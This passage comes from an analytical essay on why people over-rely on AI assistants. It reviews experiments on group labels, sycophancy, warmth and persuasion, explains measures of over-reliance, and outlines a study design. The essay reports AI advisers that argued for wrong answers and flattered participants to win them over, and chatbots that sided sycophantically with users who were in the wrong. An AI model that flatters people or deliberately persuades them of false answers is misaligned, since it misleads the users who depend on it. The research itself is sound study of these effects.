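Without feedback, students followed an adviser that had been wrong every time at least as often as one that had been right every time (48 versus 38 percent). The difference was not significant, so it does not show that they preferred the worse adviser. But all of them had started with the right answer, at an average confidence of 95 percent, and Jones and colleagues estimated that only about 3 percent would have switched by chance. Most of those who switched were therefore accepting wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected, as premise 4 describes, and no shared group was involved.

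The adviser's arguments seem to have mattered a great deal. Across all conditions, conversations led 42 percent of students to the wrong answer, while one-line messages led 17 percent to it. This suggests a way to separate the effect of a good argument from that of a shared group. If a shared group has its own effect, a maple leaf should increase reliance even on an assistant that gives its answer without an explanation.

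Feedback protected students from the bad adviser, but it seems to have made them more likely to follow a rare mistake by the good one (67 percent did, compared with 38 percent without feedback). They had some reason to trust this adviser, since they knew it had been right four times in a row. As with Daniel and his pharmacist colleagues, people can have good reasons to trust a source and still accept a wrong answer from it.

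Reliance was high from the start. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the last question was one the student had been unsure about. The adviser persuaded the student 90 percent of the time after four right answers and 89 percent after four wrong ones. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in AI advisers and lose it when they see evidence of error, rather than building it up. That is mostly right, though a comparison in their fourth experiment suggests that a good record can also increase trust. Persuasion rose from 74 percent in first conversations to 90 percent after four right answers, with true and false claims equally likely in both.

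Students also sometimes followed an adviser they distrusted. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, they rated their likelihood of following the consistently wrong adviser in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, but it still persuaded them in 61 percent of the final conversations.

These rates may not carry over to everyday use. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and the model was trying to persuade them, whereas Claire's assistant makes its mistakes by accident. But the rates show that a raw count of accepted mistakes is a poor measure of the effect of group identity. If 48 of 100 users accept a wrong answer from a Canadian assistant and 45 of 100 accept it from an unlabelled one, the label accounts for only three of the 48. When an unlabelled adviser already persuades 89 percent of people, a label can add at most 11 percentage points.

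### Human and AI advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83 percent of conversations and with the human in 65 percent, the opposite of what would be expected if they simply favoured fellow humans.

This was not a clean test of favouritism, however, because the researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, and the two kinds argued very differently. The AI's messages were about four times as long. The human advisers had to defend answers they often did not understand, and one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The percentages also include conversations where the participant agreed with the adviser from the start.

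A better comparison is among the people who had a human adviser. They could not tell whether it was human, and 53 percent thought it was an AI. Those who believed they were talking to a person were persuaded at about the same rate as those who believed they were talking to a machine (51 and 47 percent, not a significant difference). But participants formed these beliefs themselves, so the quality of the advice could have influenced what they believed.

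In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 801 people to imagine themselves in a personal conflict and read a reply about it. The researchers randomly attributed the reply to another person or to an AI, keeping the wording the same. The label had no significant effect on how far participants thought they were in the right, or on how willing they were to make amends. An AI label therefore doesn't always make people discount advice, but the experiment didn't test whether a narrower label, such as a nationality, would make them follow it more.

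### Agreement

The paper was mainly about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

In three experiments with 2,405 people, replies that took the participant's side made them surer that they were right and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the most realistic of the three, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25 percent higher on being in the right and were 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also trusted their chatbot more. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee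 and colleagues, they rated its capability and reliability 8 percent higher and its morality and integrity 9 percent higher.

But the researchers had instructed the other chatbot in that experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap in trust may therefore reflect dislike of a chatbot that blamed people, rather than extra trust in one that supported them.

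Agreement also cannot make Claire abandon a right answer. It could help to mislead her only indirectly, by building trust that affects how she responds to a later disagreement. Jones and colleagues kept this influence equal across conditions. Whatever its record, their adviser agreed with the student on two of the first four questions and always disagreed on the fifth.

Researchers could separate the effects of agreement and shared membership by comparing a Canadian assistant with an unlabelled one that agrees with Claire equally often. She should trust both equally if agreement explains her trust. If membership explains it, she should trust the Canadian one more, especially when the assistants disagree with her, because Turner expected disagreement from fellow members in particular to make people doubt themselves. She should also extend some of that trust to a second assistant with a maple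 leaf, even if it has never agreed with her. The party chatbots raised trust in AI when they agreed with people and lowered it when they disagreed, which fits the agreement explanation better.

Asking users whether an assistant seems impartial would not show whether they see it as an outside judge or as one of their own. Cheng and colleagues found that people called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. They may have seen it as an outside judge, but on Turner's account, agreement from someone similar makes an opinion look like a fact about the world, so an assistant that users see as a fellow group member could seem objective too.

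### Flattery and warmth

A chatbot can flatter someone while disagreeing with her. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in their conversations. When the AI argued against a participant's first answer, its odds of success were about two and a half times as high if its opening message flattered the participant, after allowing for features of the participant's first message, such as its length and whether it expressed disagreement. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may still have flattered people who were easier to persuade.

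Persuasion also doesn't require flattery. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still persuaded 63 percent of participants when it argued for a wrong answer in the final conversation.

The evidence on warmth is more mixed. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from either a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm chatbot gave the same answers in a friendlier style, with emojis, and opened with "Amazing question!" Each chatbot was wrong on half the questions, and participants could check its answers online.

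People had roughly double the odds of choosing the chatbot's wrong answers when it was warm (p = 0.030). The estimated effect on choosing its right answers was nearly as large but fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). This suggests that warmth made people more willing to follow its advice in general, rather than worse at telling good advice from bad. Warmth also didn't significantly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each had four options, so some people who followed the warm chatbot might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer.

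Yazan and colleagues cannot say how much of this effect came from warmth alone, because "Amazing question!" is also flattery. Cheng and colleagues varied the style of a reply separately from whether it took the participant's side. A warm, informal style did not change participants' judgements about the conflict, though it affected how moral they thought the AI was.

If warmth or flattery explains people's reliance, a charming American assistant should mislead Claire as often as a charming Canadian one, and a curt Canadian assistant should mislead her no more often than a curt American one. Another test is to vary the subject of the question, because a shared nationality should matter more for questions on which Canadians seem likely to know or see things alike, whereas a friendly manner could work on any subject.

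People also differ in how much they check answers, regardless of the chatbot. Among Yazan and colleagues' participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult them. In a survey, someone who calls her assistant "one of us" and accepts its mistakes may simply trust chatbots in general and rarely check them. Assigning labels at random addresses this problem by spreading such people evenly across the conditions.

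### Shared values

People have good reason to prefer an adviser who shares their values when the advice depends on what they care about. Someone deciding whether to give up family time for a promotion could reasonably want advice from someone who also puts family first, but that shared priority would be no reason to trust the adviser's arithmetic.

Shared values alone may not attract people to an adviser. Park and colleagues found that shared values gave an adviser an advantage only when the adviser used them to argue against the decision those values seemed to favour. When two advisers both recommended the favoured decision, the one that argued from the participant's own value was hardly more popular than the one that argued from a competing value (31 percent of choices against 29 percent).

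However, the researchers used a questionnaire about values to infer which decision participants would favour, instead of asking them. Some may have preferred the "opposite" decision, in which case the adviser they chose agreed with them completely. The dilemmas also had no correct answers, so the experiment measured whom people wanted to consult, not whether they followed bad advice.

Shared values also did not make people willing to hand over a decision. Participants declined all three advisers in 12 percent of choices about whom to consult on a new task, but in 38 percent of choices about which adviser to let act for them. Among those who picked one to act for them, no adviser was chosen significantly more often than the others.

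Researchers could test whether shared values or shared nationality matters more by giving Claire, a Canadian who puts family first, a Canadian assistant that appeals to ambition and an American one that appeals to family. She should follow the American assistant if shared values matter more. If nationality matters more, she should follow the Canadian one, unless she sees putting family first as part of being Canadian.

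### Answers that fit existing beliefs

People may also accept a wrong answer because it sounds right to them. The title of *The Chat-Chamber Effect* (Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos, 2025) refers to cases in which a chatbot gives people false information that fits their views and they do not check it. The researchers asked 114 people in India and Ireland to find out which openly LGBTQIA+ politicians their country had elected, using either Google or ChatGPT 3.5, an early version that made many such mistakes. On a question about members of India's state legislatures, 24 of the 25 people who used Google found a correct answer, compared with 3 of the 25 who used ChatGPT. ChatGPT told 16 people that no openly LGBTQIA+ person had ever been a member, and gave six others invented names.

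The researchers then interviewed 23 of the participants. ChatGPT had told one that India's parliament had four openly LGBTQIA+ members, when it had none. The participant said this "felt normal" given the growing acceptance of LGBTQIA+ people in the area. Another had never heard of a politician whom ChatGPT named, but believed the answer partly because the supposed election fell within the period covered by the model's training data.

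These interviews illustrate how a false answer can seem plausible, but they do not show that people accepted it because it fit their beliefs. Jacob and colleagues did not vary whether the answers matched what participants already thought. One participant found the chatbot's account of LGBTQIA+ politicians "a surprising revelation" and passed it on to friends, so at least one person believed an answer they had not expected. The ChatGPT users were told not to use other services during the task, which partly explains the lack of checking, although few checked afterwards either.

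An experiment could ask people what they believe, then give them wrong answers that either match or contradict those beliefs. Some answers would come from assistants labeled as members of the person's group, and others from assistants without that label. If only prior belief matters, people should accept the matching answers and reject the others, whatever the label. If shared membership also matters, people should be more likely to accept wrong answers that contradict their beliefs when the assistant has the label. Only the second result would help explain why Claire gave up a correct answer about percentages.

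### Agreement as a sign of membership

An identity theorist could reply that agreement and shared values may be how people recognize a fellow member, so they do not rival group identity as explanations. A maple leaf is easy to add to any chatbot and reveals little about it. If an assistant shares Claire's opinions and gives the reasons she would give, that is much better evidence that it sees things as she does. Self-categorization theory supports this reply, since shared opinions would increase both comparative and normative fit. Warmth could play a similar part if a label makes an assistant seem warmer, as Low German did for the robot in northern Germany.

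If the theorist is right, holding agreement constant could hide part of the group effect. Suppose Claire sees a Canadian assistant as a fellow Canadian because of its opinions, and so accepts more of its mistakes. A researcher who compares it only with assistants that share those opinions will find little difference, even though group membership explains her trust.

This reply could make the theory impossible to test. If every assistant that agrees with Claire counts as a member of her group, the theory predicts nothing beyond the familiar observation that people like to hear their own views. In the dot-guessing experiment, participants treated AI agents better when the agents agreed with them, even without any groups. The reply also does little to explain Jones and colleagues' results, in which an adviser with no group label persuaded many students despite opposing them on the question that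 mattered.

To avoid this, the theorist has to say which kinds of agreement should matter. In the 1995 experiment with "Visual" and "Tactile" groups, people responded to similarity on the trait typical of their group rather than to similarity in general, which suggests an answer. Suppose two assistants each agree with Claire on eight questions out of ten. One agrees with her on questions that she thinks divide Canadians from Americans, and the other on questions unrelated to nationality. Both then give her the same wrong answer about the price. If she merely likes agreement, she should be equally likely to accept the answer from either. If agreement matters because it makes an assistant seem like a fellow Canadian, she should accept the answer more often from the first, and the gap should widen when something has just reminded her that she is Canadian.

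## How over-reliance is scored

To compare Claire with Daniel, we have to count the mistakes each accepts, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should, and found little consensus on how to measure this.

Suppose Daniel answers 100 questions with two options each. For each one, he gives a first answer, sees what his unlabelled assistant recommends, and then gives a final answer. The assistant is right on 80 questions and wrong on 20.

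| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |

Daniel's accuracy rises from 55 percent to 74 percent. He would have scored 80 percent by always following the assistant.

### Trust questionnaires

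A questionnaire might ask Daniel how strongly he agrees, on a scale of 1 to 7, that he can trust the AI. This measures the attitude in premise 2, but it doesn't show which advice he followed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often (r = 0.425), but their questionnaire scores accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they did so.

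People's behaviour can also change while their stated trust stays the same. For *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each of 16 reviews on their own, then saw the AI's verdict and judged the review again. For half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict.

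Average trust was almost the same with highlighting (4.40 out of 7) as without it (4.45). But when participants began with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched 39 percent of the time with highlighting and 30 percent without (p = 0.05), a difference that a questionnaire alone would not have shown.

Participants who trusted the AI more adopted more of its right advice but also resisted less of its wrong advice. They therefore seem to have been more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right. However, participants rated their trust after the task, so their ratings may partly reflect how they had already behaved.

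A rating of 5 out of 7 also cannot show whether Daniel trusts the assistant too much, because nobody knows what accuracy a 5 stands for. If he instead estimated how many of its 100 answers were right, researchers could compare his estimate with the true figure of 80.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of behaviour is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all questions

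Daniel's agreement rate is 74 percent, because his final answers agree with 64 pieces of right advice and 10 pieces of wrong advice. But 45 of his first answers matched the advice before he saw it. Someone who knew every answer and ignored the assistant would still have an agreement rate of 80 percent.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore also uses the switch fraction, how often people adopt the advice when it differs from their first answer. Daniel disagreed with the assistant on 55 questions and switched on 29, so his switch fraction is 53 percent. The fraction excludes questions on which he already agreed, but it still counts the 24 switches that helped him the same as the 5 that hurt him.

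When answers are numbers, researchers can use weight of advice, the measure from Oleksa's experiment:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits the measure to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer, and applies it to advice from a GPT model about how much to pay each month to reach a financial goal.

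Weight of advice does not distinguish good advice from bad. Suppose Claire correctly works out that the $100 item ends up costing $96, but her assistant tells her $100 and she settles on $99. Her weight of advice is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. Someone who starts at $100, is told the correct answer of $96 and settles on $97 has the same weight, even though the advice made their answer more accurate.

The formula is also undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because it would require dividing by zero. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* treats such cases as missing. The weight is below 0 when people move away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it, and the paper changes these values to 0 and 1. These two problems affected only about 3 percent of its observations.

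Small gaps between the first answer and the advice can also distort an average. If Claire starts at $95, hears $96 and ends at $97, her weight is 2, although she moved only two dollars. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) checked whether such cases explained its results by recalculating the weights using only gaps of at least five units.

On two-option questions, the weight of advice is 0 or 1 when the person's first answer differs from the advice, and undefined when it matches. Daniel's average weight therefore equals his switch fraction, 53 percent.

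*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* suggests that people are probably influenced by how similar an adviser is to them, but notes that experiments seldom measure this. The large literature on advice therefore offers little direct evidence on whether people give more weight to advice from someone like themselves.

### Mistakes the advice caused

Premise 4 requires separate rates for right and wrong advice:

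over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Daniel ends up with the assistant's wrong answer on 10 of the 20 questions it gets wrong, so his over-reliance rate is 50 percent. He rejects its advice on 16 of the 80 questions it gets right, so his under-reliance rate is 20 percent.

However, only 5 of those 10 wrong answers resulted from the advice. Daniel had already made the other 5 mistakes before he saw it. Anyone testing premise 4 therefore needs to record first answers too, because counting only his final wrong answers would give 10 cases of over-reliance instead of 5.

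Schemmer and colleagues use first answers to calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Daniel's relative AI reliance is 24 ÷ 40, or 0.60. His relative self-reliance is 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67. A perfect score would be 1 on both.

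Both ratios leave out the questions on which Daniel and the assistant agreed from the start. Agreement may still do harm, because an assistant that repeats his mistake could make him surer of it or discourage him from checking. Detecting that would require recording his confidence before and after the advice. The ratios also leave out cases where a person and the assistant give different wrong answers, which can happen when a question has more than two options, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

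Different people's ratios also come from different questions. If Daniel knew more, he would start out wrong on fewer questions, and those would probably be harder. He might then be less able to recognize correct advice, and his relative AI reliance could fall even though he had become better at the task.

Asking people for a first answer can affect how they treat the advice. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who have already worked on a question may be better prepared to judge the advice, or may become attached to their own answer. Either effect could make over-reliance look rarer than it is among people who consult a chatbot before thinking about the question.

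Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 10 scored participants' final answers against the advice and 10 used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. But in 20 of the 22, participants also answered before seeing the advice, so some researchers collected first answers without making full use of them.

The other two studies label the same outcomes differently. Their scheme classifies Daniel's 24 switches from a wrong answer to right advice as "beneficial over-reliance", although these switches are the main benefit he got from the assistant. Readers therefore cannot compare over-reliance figures from different papers without checking what each figure includes.

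### Sensitivity and response criterion

A change that leads people to accept more correct advice may also lead them to accept more incorrect advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only highlighted features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation did. People may have become more willing to follow the AI without getting better at judging its advice.

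Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each piece of advice gives Daniel an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that he follows the advice when that impression is strong enough. Right advice tends to make a stronger impression than wrong advice, but some wrong advice makes a stronger impression than some right advice. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the average impressions made by right and wrong advice. The response criterion (c) is how strong an impression he requires before following advice, measured from the midpoint between those averages.

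The standard formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right advice Daniel follows, and F is the share of wrong advice he follows. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 80 percent becomes 0.84. With H = 0.80 and F = 0.50, Daniel's d' is 0.84 and his c is −0.42. A d' of 0 would mean he could not tell right advice from wrong, and a negative c means he leans towards following advice.

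Whether Daniel follows the assistant too readily depends on how often it is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. If all mistakes did equal harm, someone with Daniel's sensitivity would do best with a criterion (c) of about −1.65. He would then follow 98 percent of the right advice and 89 percent of the wrong advice, and his accuracy would rise from 74 to about 81 percent. If following wrong advice did four times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the best c would be 0, and Daniel would be following advice too readily.

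Because z is infinite for a share of 0 or 1, it is hard to use in small experiments. Yazan and colleagues' participants each saw only three wrong answers, so many could easily have followed all or none of them. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number followed and 1 to the total, so 3 out of 3 becomes 3.5 out of 4. This makes z finite, but it is still very imprecise for any one person.

The result also depends on which answers researchers count. The first row of the table treats Daniel's first answers as if they were responses to the advice. The last row covers only the 55 questions on which he initially disagreed with the advice.

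| Answers counted | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, all questions | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Final answers, all questions | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Final answers, initial disagreements only | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

If Daniel had ignored the assistant completely, his d' would still have been 0.67, because his own knowledge made him agree with right advice more often than with wrong advice. So most of his score of 0.84 need not reflect any skill at evaluating advice. His criterion also changes sign when only the questions where he disagrees with the assistant are counted. Over all questions he seems inclined to follow it, but on those he is slightly reluctant to.

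*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, and counted only cases where people disagreed with the advice. On average, people adopted the advice in 34 percent of these cases when it was right and rejected it in 80 percent when it was wrong. By these averages, people were poor at telling right advice from wrong (d' of about 0.43) and reluctant to follow either (c of about 0.63).

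Under-reliance was therefore the more common problem in these datasets, whereas Jones and colleagues' advisers persuaded most people even when the advice was wrong. The difference may come from the form of the advice, since most of the systems that Berger and colleagues studied gave a verdict or a probability, while Jones and colleagues' advisers argued their case in conversation.

Some studies combine responses to right and wrong advice into a single rate of appropriate reliance. This can hide a change in criterion, or how readily people follow advice, because when most advice is right, people can raise the rate just by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

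A maple leaf would be more likely to change users' criterion than their sensitivity, unless it affected how carefully they read the answers.

### Following too much or following the wrong advice

Daniel accepts half of the wrong advice but rejects only a fifth of the right advice, which suggests that his main problem is over-reliance. But he would have scored higher by following the assistant every time, which suggests that he relies on it too little. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this kind of contradiction by separating how often a person follows advice from how well they choose which advice to follow.

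They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. For Daniel this is again 53 percent. They then compare his score with that of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between his first answer and the assistant's on every question. If the ideal decision-maker always knew which of the two was right, Daniel's results would break down as follows:

- Always following the better single source, the assistant, would give 80 right answers.
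- Choosing perfectly on every question would give 95, because Daniel and the assistant were both wrong on the other 5.
- Following the assistant in 29 disagreements, as Daniel did, but choosing those 29 perfectly would give 84.
- Daniel's actual choices gave 74.

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that anyone could gain from combining the two sources, which here is 95 − 80, or 15 answers:

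reliance loss = (95 − 84) ÷ 15 = 0.73

discrimination loss = (84 − 74) ÷ 15 = 0.67

The ideal decision-maker would follow the assistant in 40 of the 55 disagreements, or 73 percent. Daniel's reliance level is 53 percent, so by this definition he under-relies, and he gets 11 fewer answers right as a result. He loses another 10 by choosing the wrong advice to follow. Each of his 5 harmful switches accounts for two of these, because it lost him a right answer and used up a switch that could have corrected a wrong one.

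The two losses add up to more than 1 because Daniel did worse than the assistant alone. They depend heavily on how much the ideal decision-maker could know. Nobody could always tell which of two answers was right from the question and the answers alone, so 95 is an upper limit. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases, so that the ideal decision-maker can use only patterns that recur. If nothing about Daniel's questions indicated when the assistant was wrong, the best policy would be to follow it every time. Combining the two sources would then gain nothing, and the formulas would divide by zero.

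The distinction changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI. They had suspected that explanations failed to improve people's scores because the explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so making people more sceptical in general would have helped little.

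Their method also takes into account what a person could have known, not only how the decision turned out. The over-reliance rate instead counts a sensible decision to follow a usually reliable assistant the same as following it when Daniel had good reason to trust his own answer.

### Advice in conversation

All these calculations assume that the assistant gives one answer, which the user either follows or does not. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that conversations with chatbots often don't work this way. A chatbot may give arguments for both options, or a user may accept its reasoning but reject its conclusion. The chatbot may also influence how the user frames the question several messages before she decides.

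A reply can also be partly right. Suppose Claire asks for help with a letter about a mispriced jacket, and the assistant describes the shop's refund policy correctly but miscalculates the discount. If she keeps the policy paragraph and corrects the discount, she has relied on the assistant without over-relying on it. Neither an agreement rate for the whole letter nor a measure of how much of the assistant's wording she kept would show this.

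Ibrahim and colleagues suggest running controlled studies with planted errors and recording whether users check what they are told. Researchers could then score each statement separately, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* does. That paper counts correcting an error as a hit and changing a true statement as a false alarm. This reverses the meanings of H and F used for Daniel, so over-reliance appears as a low hit rate.

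## Designing a study that can isolate a group effect

To show that a group label causes over-reliance, researchers need an experiment in which users differ only in the label they see, because an over-reliance rate only describes what users did.

### Identical answers under different labels

The claim about Claire concerns trust that accuracy does not justify, so the label must not indicate how accurate the assistant is. The simplest way to ensure this is to give every user identically worded answers and randomly choose which name and emblem appear beside them, so that the Canadian assistant is right exactly as often as the American one.

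Seaborn describes a 2014 experiment by Häring and colleagues in which all the robots were the same model, but participants cooperated more with robots from their own group than with robots from another group, and rated their own group's robots as more humanlike. A group label can therefore change several perceptions at once, so researchers should measure the obvious ones.

Many chatbot experiments changed more than the label. He and colleagues gave their two fact-checkers different news sources, so the bots' answers differed in content and accuracy. Citations also appeared as coloured badges, blue for left-leaning sources and red for right-leaning ones. Basoah and colleagues varied the agent's dialect, which meant changing its wording.

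Researchers who want real conversations instead of fixed scripts can show the group label on the user's screen and leave it out of the model's instructions, because a model told it is Canadian may write differently. Conversations could still diverge if a participant writes more warmly to an assistant she thinks is Canadian, but the label would have caused that difference.

The experimenters' words can also act as a label. Seaborn and a colleague found that most researchers who worked with the robot Pepper used gendered pronouns for it, apparently without noticing, and that participants picked up these pronouns.

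### Three labels and two nationalities

The experiment needs one assistant with a maple leaf, one with an American flag and a neutral control. Without the control, researchers cannot separate an ingroup bonus from an outgroup penalty. The neutral assistant should have an emblem too, such as a plain blue circle, so that the other two do not look more polished. Researchers should also ask its users where they think it comes from. If most Canadians assume that an unlabelled chatbot is American, the control is a mild outgroup, and the ingroup bonus will look too large.

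Recruiting Americans also helps, because the maple leaf marks an outgroup for them. Suppose Canadians accept 14 of 20 wrong answers from the Canadian assistant and 10 from the neutral one. If Americans do the same, the maple leaf probably has a good reputation with both groups, and shared membership explains little of the difference. If Americans accept 10 or fewer from the Canadian assistant, shared membership is a better explanation.

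### Right and wrong advice

Every user should receive both right and wrong advice, since premise 4 is only about wrong advice. The warmth experiment by Yazan and colleagues is a good model, and a group label could replace warmth. For each question, half of the users should get the right answer and half a wrong one. Otherwise, most of the wrong advice might be given on the hardest questions.

Most users should give a first answer before they see the advice. A second set could skip this step, to check whether answering first changes how people treat the assistant.

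Correct answers should also earn real money. Basoah and colleagues told participants that they would earn points for good decisions but never calculated any. The promise of points may have encouraged people to think, but a real payment would give them a stronger reason to reject advice they doubted.

### Making the group salient and relevant

The experiment could begin with a few questions about life in Canada to remind Canadian participants of their nationality, but Canadians in every condition must answer them. If only those using the assistant labeled Canadian answered them, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the label.

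*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) controlled for the effect of merely raising the topic in an experiment on attitudes to immigrants. Everyone, including the control group, first read the same message about immigration. The chatbot then emphasized a common identity, separate identities or both, while the control group had a conversation without these framings.

In a stronger test, researchers would remind a random half of the Canadian participants of their nationality and ask the rest about something unrelated. Self-categorization theory predicts that the maple leaf label will have a larger effect after the reminder. If the effect is just as large without the reminder, a different explanation becomes more likely.

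It is harder to make the group relevant to the questions. Turner's account suggests asking Claire about Canadian taxes rather than percentages, but if she then relies more on a Canadian assistant, she might be making a sensible guess that it is more accurate on that topic.

To keep users from treating the label as a clue to accuracy, a study can tell them that every version of the assistant runs on the same model and got 80 of the last 100 similar questions right. They then have no good reason to favour the version labelled Canadian, even on taxes. Stating the record might also leave the label little room to affect how much users rely on the assistant, so only half of them should see the record. If the label affects only users who haven't seen the record, they were probably using it to guess at accuracy. An effect that persists among users who have seen the record would be much harder to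 justify as a guess.

### Identification and perceived membership

A study needs to ask Claire separately how strongly she identifies as Canadian and whether she considers the assistant a fellow Canadian.

*Group-level self-definition and self-investment* (Leach et al., 2008) divides identification with a group into five components. Two concern how people define themselves: how typical a member they consider themselves, and how alike they think the members are. The other three concern what people have invested in the group: their solidarity with its members, their satisfaction with belonging, and how central the group is to their self-image. Leach and colleagues tested this structure in seven studies, and the components helped predict people's emotions about real relations between groups.

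*Ingroup Identification Questionnaire Items*, a version for students of French, shows the difference between investment and self-definition. "I am glad to be in my French program" measures investment, while a statement about having a lot in common with the other students measures self-definition. Turner's account depends on people expecting fellow members to see things as they do, and Claire could be glad to be Canadian without expecting other Canadians to agree with her. Self-definition should therefore better predict who follows a Canadian assistant.

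Postmes, Haslam and Jans (2012) offer a much shorter measure in *A single‐item measure of social identification*, and estimate that its reliability is good. People rate their agreement with "I identify with my group (or category)" on a seven-point scale. Reysen, Katzarska-Miller and colleagues (2013), in *Further Validation Of A Single-Item Measure Of Social Identification*, report that scores correlate with behaviour such as volunteering and voting. A single question reveals less about the study's purpose than a long questionnaire, but it cannot distinguish self-definition from satisfaction.

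Asking these questions either before or after people use the assistant can bias the results. If Claire rates how strongly she identifies as Canadian after a Canadian assistant has annoyed her, her rating may partly reflect the annoyance. Researchers who then compare strong and weak identifiers would be sorting people partly by their reaction to the label. Asking beforehand avoids this, but it may prime her to think about being Canadian. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off mathematically, and *Studying Identities with Experiments* (Klar, Leeper and Robison, 2020) discusses it for research on race, ethnicity and gender.

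For a study of chatbots, the best compromise is probably to ask about identification a week or so earlier, among questions about other groups. Researchers could also vary the timing at random to see whether it affects the results.

Existing experiments often measure participants' baseline characteristics too late. He et al. recorded participants' political leaning after they had used the bots. Yazan et al. treated trust in chatbots as a baseline tendency but measured it after the experiment, when the warm or neutral chatbot might already have changed it.

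To find out whether Claire counts the assistant as a fellow member, researchers should ask whether she thinks of it as "one of us" and whether she expects it to see things as she does. Asking only whether it is Canadian is not enough, since she could say yes because a Canadian company made it. These questions should come after her final answers so that they cannot influence those answers.

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, show why it is useful to measure perceived similarity and trustworthiness separately from trust. In teams of two, people trusted an AI teammate less than a human one, but in teams of three, they found no such gap. Their analysis linked the gap in two-person teams to how trustworthy the teammate seemed, not to how similar it seemed, which a questionnaire about trust alone could not have shown.

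### Comparing trust scores

A group label on a chatbot can raise its scores on a trust questionnaire without making people trust it more. For example, a Canadian participant might agree more strongly that "This assistant understands people like me" when the assistant displays a maple leaf, yet be no more willing to depend on its answers. Average scores are comparable across labels only if people with the same underlying trust would give the same answers on average whichever label they saw, a property called scalar invariance. Random assignment does not guarantee this, because the label itself may change how people interpret the questions.

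Psychologists seldom test for measurement invariance. In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2023) examined 929 comparisons of questionnaire scores and found that only 4 percent included an invariance test. When they ran 174 tests themselves, 26 percent reached scalar invariance and 58 percent failed completely.

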